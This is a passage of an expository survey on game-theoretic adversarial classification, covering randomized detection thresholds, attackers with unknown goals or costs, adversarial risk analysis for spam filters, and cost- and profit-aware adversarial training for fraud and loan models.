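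They calculated both for 34 detectors, using error rates measured on a real network and payoffs they chose. Compared with the best fixed threshold, committing to a random one lowered the defender's cost by 5–20% (15% on average), and the Nash strategy lowered it by 0.5–14% (9% on average). In the password example, the defender who commits uses a high threshold 54% of the time, but she uses lower ones often enough that the attacker cuts his rate by more than half. In the Nash equilibrium, he spreads his attacks almost evenly over all the thresholds she uses, so some of the stronger attacks get through.

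Their model also gives a reason to keep some thresholds that textbook practice would discard. Textbook practice is to discard a threshold when tossing a coin between two others, one on each side of it, catches more attacks for the same number of false alarms. That comparison assumes that attacks stay the same, but a strategic attacker responds to the coin toss by moving to one of the two outer thresholds, where he may do more damage.

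### An attacker who moves first

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, reverse the order. The spammer first decides how to disguise his messages, and the defender retrains her filter once she has seen them. He profits only from spam that the new filter misses, and a message that he has changed from x to x′ brings in

max(k − b·|x′ − x|, 0).

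Here k is the profit from an unaltered message and b is the amount the attacker loses per unit of change. He has to choose a disguise that still works after the defender adapts to it.

In a simulation with a single feature, good items averaged 5, bad ones averaged 1, and k was 1. Without disguise, the best filter misclassified only 0.2% of items. When disguise cost little, even a filter retrained against it missed a considerable share of the bad items. Once b reached 0.2, the attacker's equilibrium profit was close to zero, and as b rose further, the error rate fell back towards its original level. A feature therefore stays useful only if changing it costs the attacker enough, though beyond a certain point extra cost adds little. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest that defenders can raise this cost, for example if a lender verifies whether applicants own their homes.

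Brückner and Scheffer object that an attacker who reveals his disguise before the defender chooses a filter isn't behaving like an adversary. But Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues assume that the defender chooses a type of classifier and a set of features well in advance, and only retrains the classifier routinely after seeing the spam. Their model suits a defender deciding which features are worth collecting, and the model in which the defender commits first suits a defender whose filter will stay unchanged while spammers probe it.

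### Whether a defender can commit, and whether an attacker can tell

Commitment helps only if the attacker believes it. Once developers have given up constant advertisements, a store that flags half of the apps showing them catches nobody and loses 0.6 to false alarms for every malicious app. It could avoid this loss by quietly stopping, but new developers keep arriving and would soon notice. A store that expects to operate for a long time can therefore probably keep its commitment better than a defender who meets an attacker once. Korzhyk and colleagues give a case where commitment looks implausible. Air marshals could in principle fly parts of their trips as civilians, which would satisfy the condition on partial coverage. But they would have to commit to sitting still during a hijacking, and the hijackers would have to believe them.

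The attacker also has to learn the probabilities, though not the outcome of each draw. Email providers and card companies don't publish full descriptions of their defences, and Korzhyk and colleagues note that surveillance costs money and that undercover officers are hard to spot. An attacker who can't observe the defender's policy has to guess it from her utility function, which he is unlikely to know and wouldn't need if he could observe the policy.

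Small differences in probability are hard to observe. A developer would need results from about 10,000 apps to tell a detection rate of 0.51 from 0.50 with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors), but only about 100 to tell 0.60 from 0.50. The store can make the difference easier to observe by raising the rate to 0.60, which lowers its utility only to −2.22, still far better than −4.2.

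A wider margin also protects the store against mistakes about what the developer earns. Suppose constant advertisements bring him 3.5 but the store believes they bring him 3. At a detection rate of 0.51 he expects 1.46 from them, so he uses them every time and the store gets about −9.1. A rate of 0.65 would have deterred him and left the store with −2.28.

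## When the defender does not know what the attacker wants

In the last example, the store could steer developers away from constant advertisements because it knew what they earned. Most defenders know less about their attackers, so they may be tempted to assume nothing about an attacker's goals and prepare for the worst he can do.

### The argument for assuming the worst

The argument is that a defender who does not know the attacker's utility should use her worst-case strategy, because it limits her loss whatever that utility is.

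Almost every defender is unsure what the attacker wants, but few know nothing at all. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, point out that a seller on an online marketplace wants his products to look better or more expensive than they are, and an impostor wants a higher security clearance, and that neither gains from the opposite mistake. A defender with records of past attacks can try to infer what the attackers were after. Economists distinguish risk, where the possibilities come with probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, where they do not. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) applies that distinction to classifiers whose subjects try to game them. Worst-case reasoning suits Knightian uncertainty, but a bank with ten years of fraud records can do better than plan for the worst case.

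The second premise is the familiar worst-case guarantee of min-max training. Ehrenberg and colleagues restate it as a worst case over utilities. Suppose the attacker's utility u assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of true and predicted labels, and let δ_u be the change to the input that he would then choose. Standard adversarial training amounts to solving

min over θ of max over u of E [ L(θ, x + δ_u, y) ],

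where L is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The worst of these utilities for the defender is the one that gives 1 to every error.

The guarantee relies on two restrictions. All these attackers choose from the same set of changes, and the loss treats all errors alike.

The app store example shows why the first restriction matters. The store's guarantee covers every developer who chooses between few, many and constant advertisements, but not one whose app steals passwords. The guarantee also holds only if normal apps stay as they are. If the store always flags constant advertisements, its loss from false alarms is 1.2 per malicious app. A saboteur could raise that loss to 8 by corrupting an advertising library so that every honest app showed constant advertisements. The SpamBayes attacker who made the filter block legitimate mail did much the same thing.

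The second restriction matters because the worst case measured in errors can differ greatly from the worst case measured in damage. In the earlier example, a store that treats all missed attacks alike flags nothing. If few, many and constant advertisements actually do it 1, 2 and 10 units of damage, both profit-seekers and saboteurs will choose constant advertisements under this policy, and the store's payoff will be −10 against either.

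### What the guarantee costs

Even when the guarantee covers the right attacks and the right losses, the conclusion still depends on the premise that the strategy with the best guarantee is the best one to use. This premise holds in games that pass the equivalence test with f = 0, because the defender's Nash strategy in those games is also a worst-case strategy, so she gives up nothing by choosing the guarantee. The store's game has a nonzero f, because the store loses 10 from constant advertisements but a profit-seeking developer gains only 3. Detection still moves 4 from the developer to the store. The store loses 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 to false alarms if it always flags constant advertisements, and 8 × 0.25 = 2 if it always flags many advertisements.

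The store's worst-case policy is to flag constant advertisements every time and nothing else. A developer who wants to do as much damage as possible still uses them, because the store loses 10 − 4 = 6 even when it detects them and at most 2 from his other options. The store gets −6 − 1.2 = −7.2, and no policy guarantees it more. A developer who wants profit would get 3 − 4 = −1 from constant advertisements, so he uses many advertisements instead, and the store gets −2 − 1.2 = −3.2.

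The policy tuned to the profit-seeker flags many advertisements with probability 1/4 and constant advertisements with probability just over 1/2. Against the profit-seeker, the store loses about 1 to the attack and 1.1 to false alarms, as calculated earlier, for a total payoff of −2.1. A damage-maximiser uses constant advertisements, so the store loses about 10 − 4 × 1/2 = 8 to the attack and 1.1 to false alarms, for a total payoff of about −9.1.

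| Store's policy | Against a profit-seeker | Against a damage-maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Always flag constant advertisements | −3.2 | −7.2 |
| Policy tuned to the profit-seeker | −2.1 | −9.1 |

Compared with the other policy, the worst-case policy raises the store's loss by 1.1 if the developer wants money and lowers it by 1.9 if he wants to do damage. If these were the store's only two options, it should choose the worst-case policy when it thinks more than about 37% of malicious developers want to do damage.

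Both results against the profit-seeker assume that he knows the policy. This favors a fixed rule, because developers will learn much sooner that the store removes every app with constant advertisements than that it removes slightly more than half of them.

Ehrenberg and colleagues measured a similar loss for image classifiers on CIFAR-10. On unaltered photographs, an ordinary network was 93.1% accurate and an adversarially trained one was 79.8% accurate, which is 13.3 percentage points lower. The adversarially trained network was 45.5% accurate against an attacker who wanted any error. It averaged 69.9% against attackers who gained from only one particular wrong label per class, and 58.5% against attackers who gained from three.

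One proposal is for the defender to write down a set of utilities the attacker might have and train against the worst of them. Including every possible utility gives adversarial training, and an empty set gives ordinary training. With a smaller set, the model loses less accuracy on unaltered inputs, but the set may leave out the attacker's real utility. In experiments, the harm from training against the wrong utility was often manageable.

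### Attacker types with probabilities

A defender who can assign a probability to each type of attacker doesn't have to prepare for the worst one. In Roussillon and Loiseau's game, the attacker is of type i with probability pᵢ, and each type has its own gain Gᵢ(a) and its own loss Fᵢ(a) if detected. The defender loses what the attacker gains, so she is also uncertain about her own losses. She also loses H(a) when she flags normal behaviour a.

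With a single attacker, the defender's problem came down to choosing z, the utility she leaves him. Now she chooses one number zᵢ for each type. The lowest detection probabilities that hold every type to his number are

π(a) = max over i of (Gᵢ(a) − zᵢ)/(Gᵢ(a) + Fᵢ(a)), or 0 if that is negative,

so the type whom behaviour a tempts most determines how often she flags it. With ρ as the probability of an attack and n(a) as the frequency of behaviour a among normal users, she chooses the zᵢ to

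minimise ρ Σ pᵢzᵢ + (1 − ρ) Σ H(a)n(a)π(a).

As before, a random threshold t on π(a) produces these probabilities. If gains and losses are linear in the features, each t gives one linear classifier per attacker type, and the defender flags anything that at least one of these classifiers flags.

The store can use the same formula if it thinks that a share s of malicious developers want to do damage. Constant advertisements cost the store more than they earn a profit-seeker. The model does not allow this, but it doesn't matter if the store announces a policy that deters him from using them. Raising the detection probability for constant advertisements from 1/2 to 1 costs another 0.6 in false alarms and saves 2 whenever the developer wants damage, which is worthwhile if s is above 0.3. Flagging many advertisements a quarter of the time costs 0.5 and saves 1 whenever the developer wants profit,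 which is worthwhile if s is below 0.5. Between 0.3 and 0.5, the store should do both. This gives it −2.7 against a profit-seeker and −7.7 against a damage-maximiser, and on average it beats both policies in the table. Below 0.3, the store should use the tuned policy and accept −9.1 when it faces a damage-maximiser.

A type of attacker can benefit from being rare. Roussillon and Loiseau simulated two types with opposite preferences over 101 levels of attack. When both were equally likely, the first type could use more rewarding attacks than when it was the only type, because the defender had less reason to look for it. When the second type made up only 5% of attackers, the first got nearly the same rewards as when it was the only type, and the second could use more rewarding attacks.

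The defender can train this classifier without knowing how normal users behave or how common each type is. Her objective is an average over cases, so she can replace it with the average over a labelled sample and solve a linear program whose size depends on the sample, not on the number of possible behaviours. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the chance of missing the exact optimum shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, though the rate may be very slow. In random games with four types and 524,288 possible behaviours, 100 training examples were enough for a nearly optimal result. They also give a version for a defender who learns from cases as they arrive. She lowers zᵢ a little each time an attacker of type i appears, and raises the values again after normal cases that she might have flagged.

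They illustrated such a policy with 284,807 card payments made by European customers in September 2013, 0.17% of them fraudulent. They replaced the recorded frauds with a strategic thief who gains the amount of a payment if it goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. Blocking a genuine payment costs the bank a fixed fraction of its amount. When this fraction was 0.6%, the bank flagged €700 payments about 90% of the time, and when it was 7.4%, the bank flagged them about 10% of the time. By the formula above, π = 1 − z/700, so the thief's expected gain is roughly €70 in the first case and €630 in the second.

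The card example has only one attacker type, whose utility the bank knows, so it is not evidence that types help in practice. The method does not require the defender to estimate how normal users behave, though she usually has plenty of data on them, but she still has to quantify every attacker type's gains and losses for each example in the sample.

### Simulating the attacker's decision

Even in games with types, both sides know the possible types, their probabilities and all the payoffs. Adversarial risk analysis, a method from decision theory, drops this assumption and is used to advise only one side. The defender treats the attacker's choice as a random event and estimates its probabilities by simulating the attacker's decision many times, with different guesses about what he wants and believes. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and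 colleagues, 2018) applies this method to the spam model of Dalvi and colleagues.

An ordinary spam filter estimates the probability of spam as if the message it receives were the original. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) writes this probability as P(y | X = x′), where X is the message before any attack and x′ is the message that arrived. The filter should instead use P(y | X′ = x′), where X′ is the message after a possible attack. To calculate this, the defender needs q(x → x′), the probability that a spammer with message x turns it into x′.

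Naveiro and colleagues estimate q by simulation:

1. Draw the spammer's gain from a delivered message, his loss from a blocked one, his cost per changed word and his appetite for risk from distributions that express the defender's uncertainty about them.
2. For each possible disguise, draw his belief about the probability that the filter will catch it.
3. Find the disguise with the highest expected utility for him.
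4. Repeat this many times. The share of draws in which he turns x into x′ is the estimate of q(x → x′).

The filter then flags x′ if

[u_D(+, +) − u_D(−, +)] P(+) Σ P(x | +) q(x → x′) > [u_D(−, −) − u_D(+, −)] P(−) P(x′ | −),

where the sum runs over every message x that could have become x′. The left side is the expected benefit of catching spam and the right side the expected loss from blocking legitimate mail. If the defender knew the spammer's utility and beliefs exactly, every q would be 0 or 1.

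Suppose, with invented numbers, that x′ makes up 1% of legitimate mail and only 0.2% of undisguised spam. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common and both errors are equally bad, an ordinary filter lets x′ through. But a spammer can also produce x′ by adding a harmless word to a common message that makes up 3% of undisguised spam. If the defender thinks there is an 80% chance that the spammer would do this, she expects x′ to make up at least 0.8 × 3% = 2.4% of arriving spam. That is more than its 1% share of legitimate mail, so she flags it.

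Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on 4,601 emails, with a spammer who could add one word to each message. An ordinary naive Bayes filter was 76% accurate and missed half of the spam, while the new filter was 92% accurate and missed 18%. False alarms fell from about 7% to 2%, for the same reason as in the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues. The new filter was more accurate on disguised mail than the ordinary filter was on unaltered mail. In two other collections, with two added words, the ordinary filter missed all of the spam, while a faster version of the new filter missed 31% in one and 6% in the other.

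In these tests, however, the defender had a good idea of what the spammer wanted. He gained exactly 5 from a delivered message, and her estimate of that gain had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Naveiro and colleagues then let his beliefs about the filter differ from what she expected, and compared their filter with one that treated her best guess about those beliefs as certain. When her guess was nearly right, the two did about equally well, except that the new filter did worse if she allowed for too much uncertainty. When her guess was far off, the new filter did better, and its accuracy never fell below 87%. This is good evidence that the method tolerates mistakes about what the attacker believes, but the tests did not vary what he wanted in the same way.

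The spammer's beliefs are also the hardest part to model. What he expects from the filter depends on what he thinks the defender expects from him, which depends on what he thinks she thinks he expects, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop at the first level and centre his belief on the defender's own estimate of the probability that the message is spam. The calculation is also slow, because a message with n words can have 2ⁿ possible originals. Limiting the number of added words speeds it up, as does sampling the possible originals. Accuracy was still about 90% with a random half of them.

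In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020), Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues from the same group later moved most of this work into training by simulating attacks while the classifier trains. This makes the approach practical for large problems if the classifier is differentiable. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) covers the attacker's side, including attacks that distort a model's confidence as well as its predictions.

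Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, replace the attacker's decision with a probability distribution over altered inputs. Standard adversarial training is the limiting case in which the defender is certain which attack will come. A network trained on handwritten digits with their version of standard adversarial training was 14% accurate under a 50-step gradient attack. Adding random noise to the training attacks raised this to 67%, with accuracy on unaltered digits at 96%. The baseline was weak, though, because it trained only on one-step attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues use many steps. The experiments also leave out the attacker's gains and costs, so the defender is unsure how the attacker will try to mislead the model, but not what he would gain by it.

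### A range of possible costs

Sometimes the defender knows what the attacker wants but not what it costs the attacker to get it. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) studies this problem for a defender who must choose one classifier without experimenting first.

The result can be very sensitive to the cost the defender assumes. The school that required 90 books, in order to admit children from homes with more than 50, assumed that each book costs 0.05. If books cost only 0.04, families will buy up to 49, and the school will also admit children from homes with 41 to 50 books. If half of the applicants come from such homes, half of the school's decisions are wrong.

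Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove a general result of this kind for linear classifiers. For any two cost functions in their family that assign even slightly different costs to the features, some population has a perfect classifier under each cost function. But on that population, every classifier that is perfect under one cost function is no better than chance under the other.

That population is an artificial worst case, so they also consider two classes that follow normal distributions. Let m be the distance from the centre of each class to the boundary between them, σ the standard deviation and e the defender's mistake about how far people will move. The mistake then adds

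Φ(m/σ) − ½ [ Φ((m − e)/σ) + Φ((m + e)/σ) ]

to the error rate, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m is 3σ, a defender who knows the cost is wrong 0.13% of the time. If e is σ, the error rate rises to about 1.1%, and if e is 3σ, to 25%.

Small errors in the defender's estimate of the attacker's costs matter most for the features that cost least to change. An attacker with a budget of 2 can move a feature 100 units if each unit costs 0.02, and 200 units if each unit costs 0.01. If the true cost is 1.00 per unit and the estimate is 1.01, the same error of 0.01 changes the distance by only about 0.02 units.

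The school can't solve the problem by guessing a low price for books to be safe. If a book really costs 0.0625, families will buy at most 31, and the school's requirement of 90 then shuts out children from homes with 51 to 58 books, whom it wanted to admit. This objection is weaker for a spam filter, because legitimate senders do not disguise their mail. A defender who assumes that spam is easier to disguise than it is may cause more false alarms, but she will not miss more spam than she planned for.

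Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose that the defender choose a set C of plausible costs and minimise her loss under the worst of them. Suppose the school believes that a book costs between 0.04 and 0.0625, and that every number of books is equally common among homes. If it requires 91 books, it wrongly admits homes with 42 to 50 books at the lowest price and wrongly rejects homes with 51 to 59 at the highest. In either case, it misclassifies homes at nine different book counts. Any other requirement makes more mistakes at one end of the price range.

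With many features, the search is harder, but one simplification makes it manageable. For a linear classifier with weights w, all that matters about a cost function is the most that anybody would raise their score, which Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld call u*‖w‖*. Here u* is the greatest distance worth paying for, and ‖w‖* is the largest gain in score per unit of distance under that cost. The defender solves

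min over w of max over costs in C of the average of max(0, 1 − y(w·x + u*‖w‖*)),

with y = +1 for people she should accept and −1 for the others. To find the worst cost for given weights, she only has to search over the single number ‖w‖*. The minimisation over w is not convex, but adding a penalty proportional to ‖w‖* makes it so. They prove that their algorithms then approach the best worst-case solution to the penalised problem.

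This is again worst-case reasoning, but over a set that the defender chooses. The guarantee holds even if the cost changes later, as long as it stays inside the set.

The defender's own choices may change the attacker's costs. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, give the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In their model, this year's classifier determines the set of costs that next year's applicants might face. In simulations based partly on admissions data, a college that took this into account accepted a worse result in the first year for a better one in the second. Its total loss fell, partly because its first choice made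 later gaming more expensive for applicants.

### A spy who behaves like a spammer

A defender may be able to infer an attacker's goal by watching him for a while. *A Network Security Classification Game* (Bao, Kreidl and Musacchio, 2012) models an attacker who is a spy with probability s and otherwise a spammer. The spammer mostly attacks a mail server and hits the file server by accident a fraction θ₀ of the time. The spy wants the files and chooses the fraction θ of his attacks that target the file server. A higher θ gets him more files but lets the defender identify him sooner.

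The defender watches N attacks and then decides which type she faces. Each hit on the file server is worth h to the spy, and γ, slightly below 1, is the discount factor for each further period. If she recognises him with probability π, his utility is

U_A = hθ(1 − πγᴺ)/(1 − γ).

This is what he would earn if he could continue forever, minus what he loses when she recognises him. Her utility is

U_D = −sU_A − (1 − s)[ φγᴺH + b(1 − θ₀)(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) ],

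where φ is the probability that she takes a spammer for a spy, H is the cost of that mistake and b is the cost of each hit on the mail server. Watching longer makes her decision more reliable, but the attacks continue in the meantime.

The last term of U_D doesn't depend on the spy's choice, so the game passes the equivalence test with λ = s and f = 0. An equilibrium exists if both sides can randomise over their plans. Bao and colleagues looked for equilibria in which neither side randomises, and usually found none when N was fixed in advance. In one case, 1% of attackers were spies and spammers hit the file server 10% of the time. If the defender expected θ to be below about 0.375, telling the two apart was not worthwhile, so she treated everyone as a spammer and the spy attacked the file server every time. Once she expected 0.375, she watched 17 attacks and the spy's best response dropped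 to 0.27, so no value she could expect matched what the spy would do in response.

An equilibrium usually appeared when the defender could stop watching at any time. After each attack, she updates the probability that she faces a spy, and she decides once it rises above an upper threshold or falls below a lower one. In the same case, the spy's equilibrium θ was 0.244 and the thresholds were 0.773 and 0.007. Each hit on the file server multiplies the odds of a spy by 0.244/0.1 = 2.44, and each hit on the mail server multiplies them by 0.756/0.9 = 0.84. Starting from a probability of 1%, she needs seven file-server hits in a row to classify the attacker as a spy, but two or three mail-server hits in a row to classify him as a spammer. About half of all spies would start with such a run of mail-server hits and pass as spammers almost at once. When spies made up 10% of attackers, the defender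 was more suspicious and the spy lowered θ to 0.146, close to the 0.1 rate at which spammers hit the file server by accident.

Bao and colleagues assume that the spy keeps the same θ throughout. They prove that hitting the file server at random with a fixed probability gives the defender the least evidence, on average, for a given number of file-server hits. But once the defender had decided he was a spammer, he would do better to attack the file server every time. In the model she never reconsiders her decision, but a real defender would probably notice such an abrupt change.

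## Training classifiers against attackers with costs and gains

Most of the defenders discussed so far choose a threshold, a few probabilities or the weights of a linear filter. A defender with a large neural network usually trains it on simulated attacks, and she can account for the attacker's costs and gains by changing which attacks the simulation allows.

### Prices instead of distances

Standard adversarial training limits how far an attacker can move an input from the original. This makes some sense for images, because all pixels measure the same kind of thing and small changes leave the picture looking the same. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that it makes little sense for tables of records, where each column has its own meaning. Their example is a fraud detector that sees the amount of a payment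 and the device that sent it. There is no obvious way to decide whether a change from $200 to $201 is smaller than a change from an Android phone to an iPhone. It also matters little whether anybody would notice the change, since a thief gains more by getting $2,000 past the detector instead of $200, even though that is a large change.

Kireev and colleagues therefore limit the attacker by money. Let x be the original record, y its true label and x′ an altered version. K(x, x′) is the attack cost, and G(x′) is the gain if the classifier c gives x′ the wrong label. A cost-bounded attacker has a budget ε and looks for any x′ with

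c(x′) ≠ y and K(x, x′) ≤ ε.

A utility-bounded attacker looks for any x′ that brings him a profit of at least τ:

c(x′) ≠ y and G(x′) − K(x, x′) ≥ τ.

If he cannot change the gain, then G(x′) = G(x), and his second condition becomes

K(x, x′) ≤ G(x) − τ.

The utility bound is also a budget, but it differs from record to record. In the card-fraud experiments of Kireev and colleagues, disguising the device costs $0.10, a new email domain costs $0.20 and a new payment card costs $20. A cost-bounded attacker with a budget of $10 never buys a card. A utility-bounded attacker with τ = 0 won't buy one for a $15 payment but will for a $500 payment.

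The attacker's utility here leaves out the detection cost in the general form, because the attacker can query the classifier as often as he likes and submits only versions that he knows will pass. Where some risk of detection remains, Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from the gain. The attacker also accepts any version with a profit of at least τ instead of looking for the most profitable one.

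### Searching for a profitable change

To find such a version, Kireev and colleagues treat all possible versions of a record as a network in which each step changes one feature and has a price. The attacker starts from the original record, tries every single step, and takes the one with the highest

[s(x″) − s(x′)] / K(x′, x″).

Here x′ is the current version, x″ is the next one, and s is the classifier's score for the label he wants. He continues until the label flips or he can't afford another step. In an invented example, disguising the device raises the score by 0.02 and using a new card raises it by 0.4. Disguising the device raises the score by 0.2 per dollar and the new card by only 0.02, so he disguises the device first.

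This search needs only the classifier's scores, so it works on decision trees as well as neural networks. Because it never reconsiders a step, it can find attacks that cost more than necessary. Its attacks cost on average 1.03 times the minimum against TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data, and 1.8 times the minimum across all the models tested. The median attack cost the minimum, but a few cost over 100 times that.

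One test dataset contains Twitter accounts, some of which belong to bots. With no limit on spending, the search got 87% of correctly classified accounts past the detectors, but only 22% at a profit. A test that ignored gains would therefore have counted many successes that a profit-seeking attacker wouldn't want.

### A simulated attacker who can buy half a card

Adversarial training requires many simulated attacks, and this search may call the classifier thousands of times for each. Kireev and colleagues therefore train against a simplified attacker who follows gradients, as in standard adversarial training. Gradients are useful only for features that can change by small amounts, but a payment either comes from a new card or doesn't, so they let the simulated attacker change such features partway. If (1, 0) stands for a debit card and (0, 1) for a credit card, he may also choose (0.5, 0.5),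 for $10 instead of the $20 for a full switch. For numerical features, such as income, he pays one price per unit for increases and another for decreases.

No real change costs more under these rules than before. The simulated attacker can therefore do everything a real one could afford, along with some things that nobody could do. Writing K̄ for the relaxed cost, the training objective is

min over θ of E [ max over δ with K̄(x, x + δ) ≤ ε(x) of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

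Setting ε(x) = ε trains the model against a cost-bounded attacker, and setting ε(x) = max(0, G(x) − τ) trains it against a utility-bounded one. The inner search is the usual projected gradient descent, except that it projects each result onto the set of changes whose cost is at most ε(x).

This training requires gradients, which decision trees do not have. *FraudBench* (2026) points out that fraud detection relies heavily on tree models such as XGBoost, so this is a serious restriction. A bank that uses such a model can test it with the greedy search but can't harden it with this method.

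### What the attacks earned

A defender can always protect herself completely by ignoring every feature that an attacker might change. Hardening is worthwhile only if it leaves her with a more accurate model than that. Kireev and colleagues therefore measured accuracy with and without those features:

| | Twitter bots | Card fraud | Home loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | about 3,400 | about 600,000 | about 300,000 |
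| Ordinary model | 0.775 | 0.755 | 0.680 |
| Model without changeable features | 0.773 | 0.685 | 0.556 |
| Random guessing | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

The changeable features add almost nothing on the Twitter data, so the defender should drop them. They add seven percentage points on card fraud and more than twelve on home loans, so a better defence could preserve some of that gain.

Undefended models were easy to exploit. In card fraud, a cost-bounded attacker made an average profit of about $10 to $125 per successful attack, depending on the model. Profit was highest against TabNet, where the attacker could turn nearly every test record into a successful attack. The attack success rate was at least 50 percentage points lower for logistic regression, but that model was only 62% accurate. In home loans, the average profit was $400,000 to $600,000, because the attacker counts the whole loan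 as gain.

Hardening worked well when the defender assumed the right attacker. Only attackers who exceeded the assumed budget evaded a model trained against a cost-bounded attacker. In card fraud, only attackers willing to accept a profit below the assumed τ evaded a model trained against a utility-bounded attacker.

### Training against the wrong attacker

A defender may well be wrong about which of these attackers she faces, so Kireev and colleagues also tested each defence against the other attacker. For card fraud, training against an attacker with a fixed budget also helped against profit-seekers. For home loans it barely helped, and some models did worse than the undefended one. For example, profit-seekers made more on average against the model trained with an assumed budget of $4,000 than against the undefended model.

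The likely reason is that $4,000 is less than 1% of a $500,000 loan. Training against this budget encourages the model to rely on features that cost more than $4,000 to change, but an applicant with $500,000 at stake can afford to change those too. The worst-case guarantee doesn't help the lender because it only covers spending up to $4,000, and this applicant spends far more.

The increase in profit is compatible with a smaller total loss, because the measure averages only over successful attacks. Suppose two frauds succeed and bring in $50 and $150. A defence that stops the smaller one raises the average profit from $100 to $150, although the total falls from $200 to $150. The increase does show, however, that the defence failed to stop the attacks that matter most. *FraudBench* warns more generally that conclusions about robustness may reflect the way a model was tested.

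Training against a profit-seeking attacker generalized much better, as it also made the models more robust against cost-bounded attackers on both datasets. On home loans, even training with a margin of $1 million reduced the success rate of attacks by 40% without lowering accuracy. With that margin, the simulated attacker has a budget only for loans above $1 million, so training on all other loans proceeds as usual.

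Kireev and colleagues conclude that a defender who does not know the attacker's objective should train against a profit-seeking attacker. At any given accuracy, this training left profit-seeking attackers less profit than training against a fixed budget did. Against cost-bounded attackers, it did better when the attacker's budget was large and worse when it was small.

### What the prices rest on

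The dollar figures in these experiments are rough. Kireev and colleagues took the $20 price of a payment card from darknet markets in the United States, and the prices of a new device and email domain are guesses about the effort involved. The three changes the model allows cost $20.30 together, so an attacker with $30 can afford all of them. This probably explains why training against a budget of $30 reduced accuracy so much that dropping the three features was better.

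The home-loan prices are rougher still. A new phone number costs $10, the price of a SIM card on darknet markets. Temporarily transferring a car to another owner costs $100, and a fake university diploma costs $1,000. To raise a credit score, the applicant pays someone with an excellent score to share credit with him, at $10,000 a time. Each payment is assumed to take him halfway to the maximum score of 1, so the cost of moving from x to x′ is

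$10,000 × log₂[(1 − x)/(1 − x′)].

Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95. Kireev and colleagues present this as an illustration, since only the scoring agencies know how they calculate their scores.

The gains are probably less realistic than the costs. They equal the full amount of the payment or loan or, in the Twitter data, the number of followers, as if each were worth a dollar. Thieves usually keep only part of what their victims lose. The thief in an earlier example, who earned $20 from a card that cost the bank $1,000, would make nothing if he had to buy a new card first. The reported profits are best treated as upper estimates.

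Kireev and colleagues note that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. But a bound that is far too low makes the defender give up useful features unnecessarily. They say the main limitation of their defences is the reliance on such estimates.

They also tested attackers who can change their gain by raising the amount of a payment, at a cost of $1 for each extra dollar. Both kinds of training still helped, but preparing the model for attackers with lower profit targets no longer reliably made it more robust. This was a mild test, because each extra dollar only repays its own cost. An attacker who could raise the amount for free would have a much stronger reason to do so.

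### Weighting some errors above others

An earlier line of work assigned different values to different errors but kept the limit on how far an attacker can alter an input. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, observed that standard methods are designed to prevent every error, although only some errors benefit an attacker. Classifying a malicious program as harmless creates a security problem, for example, but the reverse error is mostly a nuisance.

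They let the defender fill in a table C, where C_jk is the harm done when an attacker makes an input of class j look like class k. Training then minimises

average cross-entropy + α Σ_j (1/N_j) Σ_i log(1 + Σ_k C_jk e^(−J_i(k))).

The cross-entropy is measured on unaltered inputs, and α sets the weight of robustness relative to ordinary accuracy. The sum over i covers the N_j training inputs of class j. J_i(k) is a guaranteed lower bound on the correct class's score minus class k's score under any change the attacker is allowed to make. If it is positive, no allowed change can make the network classify input i as class k. Errors with C_jk = 0 drop out of the sum, so the network is not trained to be robust against them.

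Zhang and Evans compared this method with training that treats all errors alike. On handwritten digits, they measured the share of inputs for which they could not rule out a successful attack. The method reduced this share from 10.1% to 1.0% when the only error that mattered was mistaking a 4 for a 9, but only from 13.1% to 9.4% when every error on an even digit mattered. It helps most when few errors matter, because training can then ignore many others.

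They also modelled a forger who alters the numbers on cheques. Turning a digit j into a larger digit k has a cost of (k − j)², so changing a 1 into a 9 counts 64 times as much as changing it into a 2. The average cost fell from 2.25 to 0.95, while the error rate on unaltered digits rose only from 3.39% to 3.47%. This average overstates what the forger can do, because it adds up all the errors he could cause on a digit, though he can cause only one.

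The table C lists the defender's losses, which may differ from the attacker's gains. It also assigns the same value to every error of a given kind, so in fraud detection, which has only two classes, a missed fraud of $10 counts as much as one of $10,000. Kireev and colleagues' training objective avoids this by using the attacker's gain from each record.

Later work has mainly made cost-sensitive robustness practical for larger networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2025, classify many copies of an input with random noise added and take a vote. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes and a rival class gets a share q, no change smaller than

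r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

can make the rival win. Here σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The standard method uses the strongest rival, while Xin and colleagues use the strongest rival that would cause harm. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a photograph of a cat gets 60% of its votes for cat, 35% for dog and 5% for truck. The standard method guarantees the label up to a distance of 0.16. If only confusion with a truck matters, the guarantee extends to 0.47.

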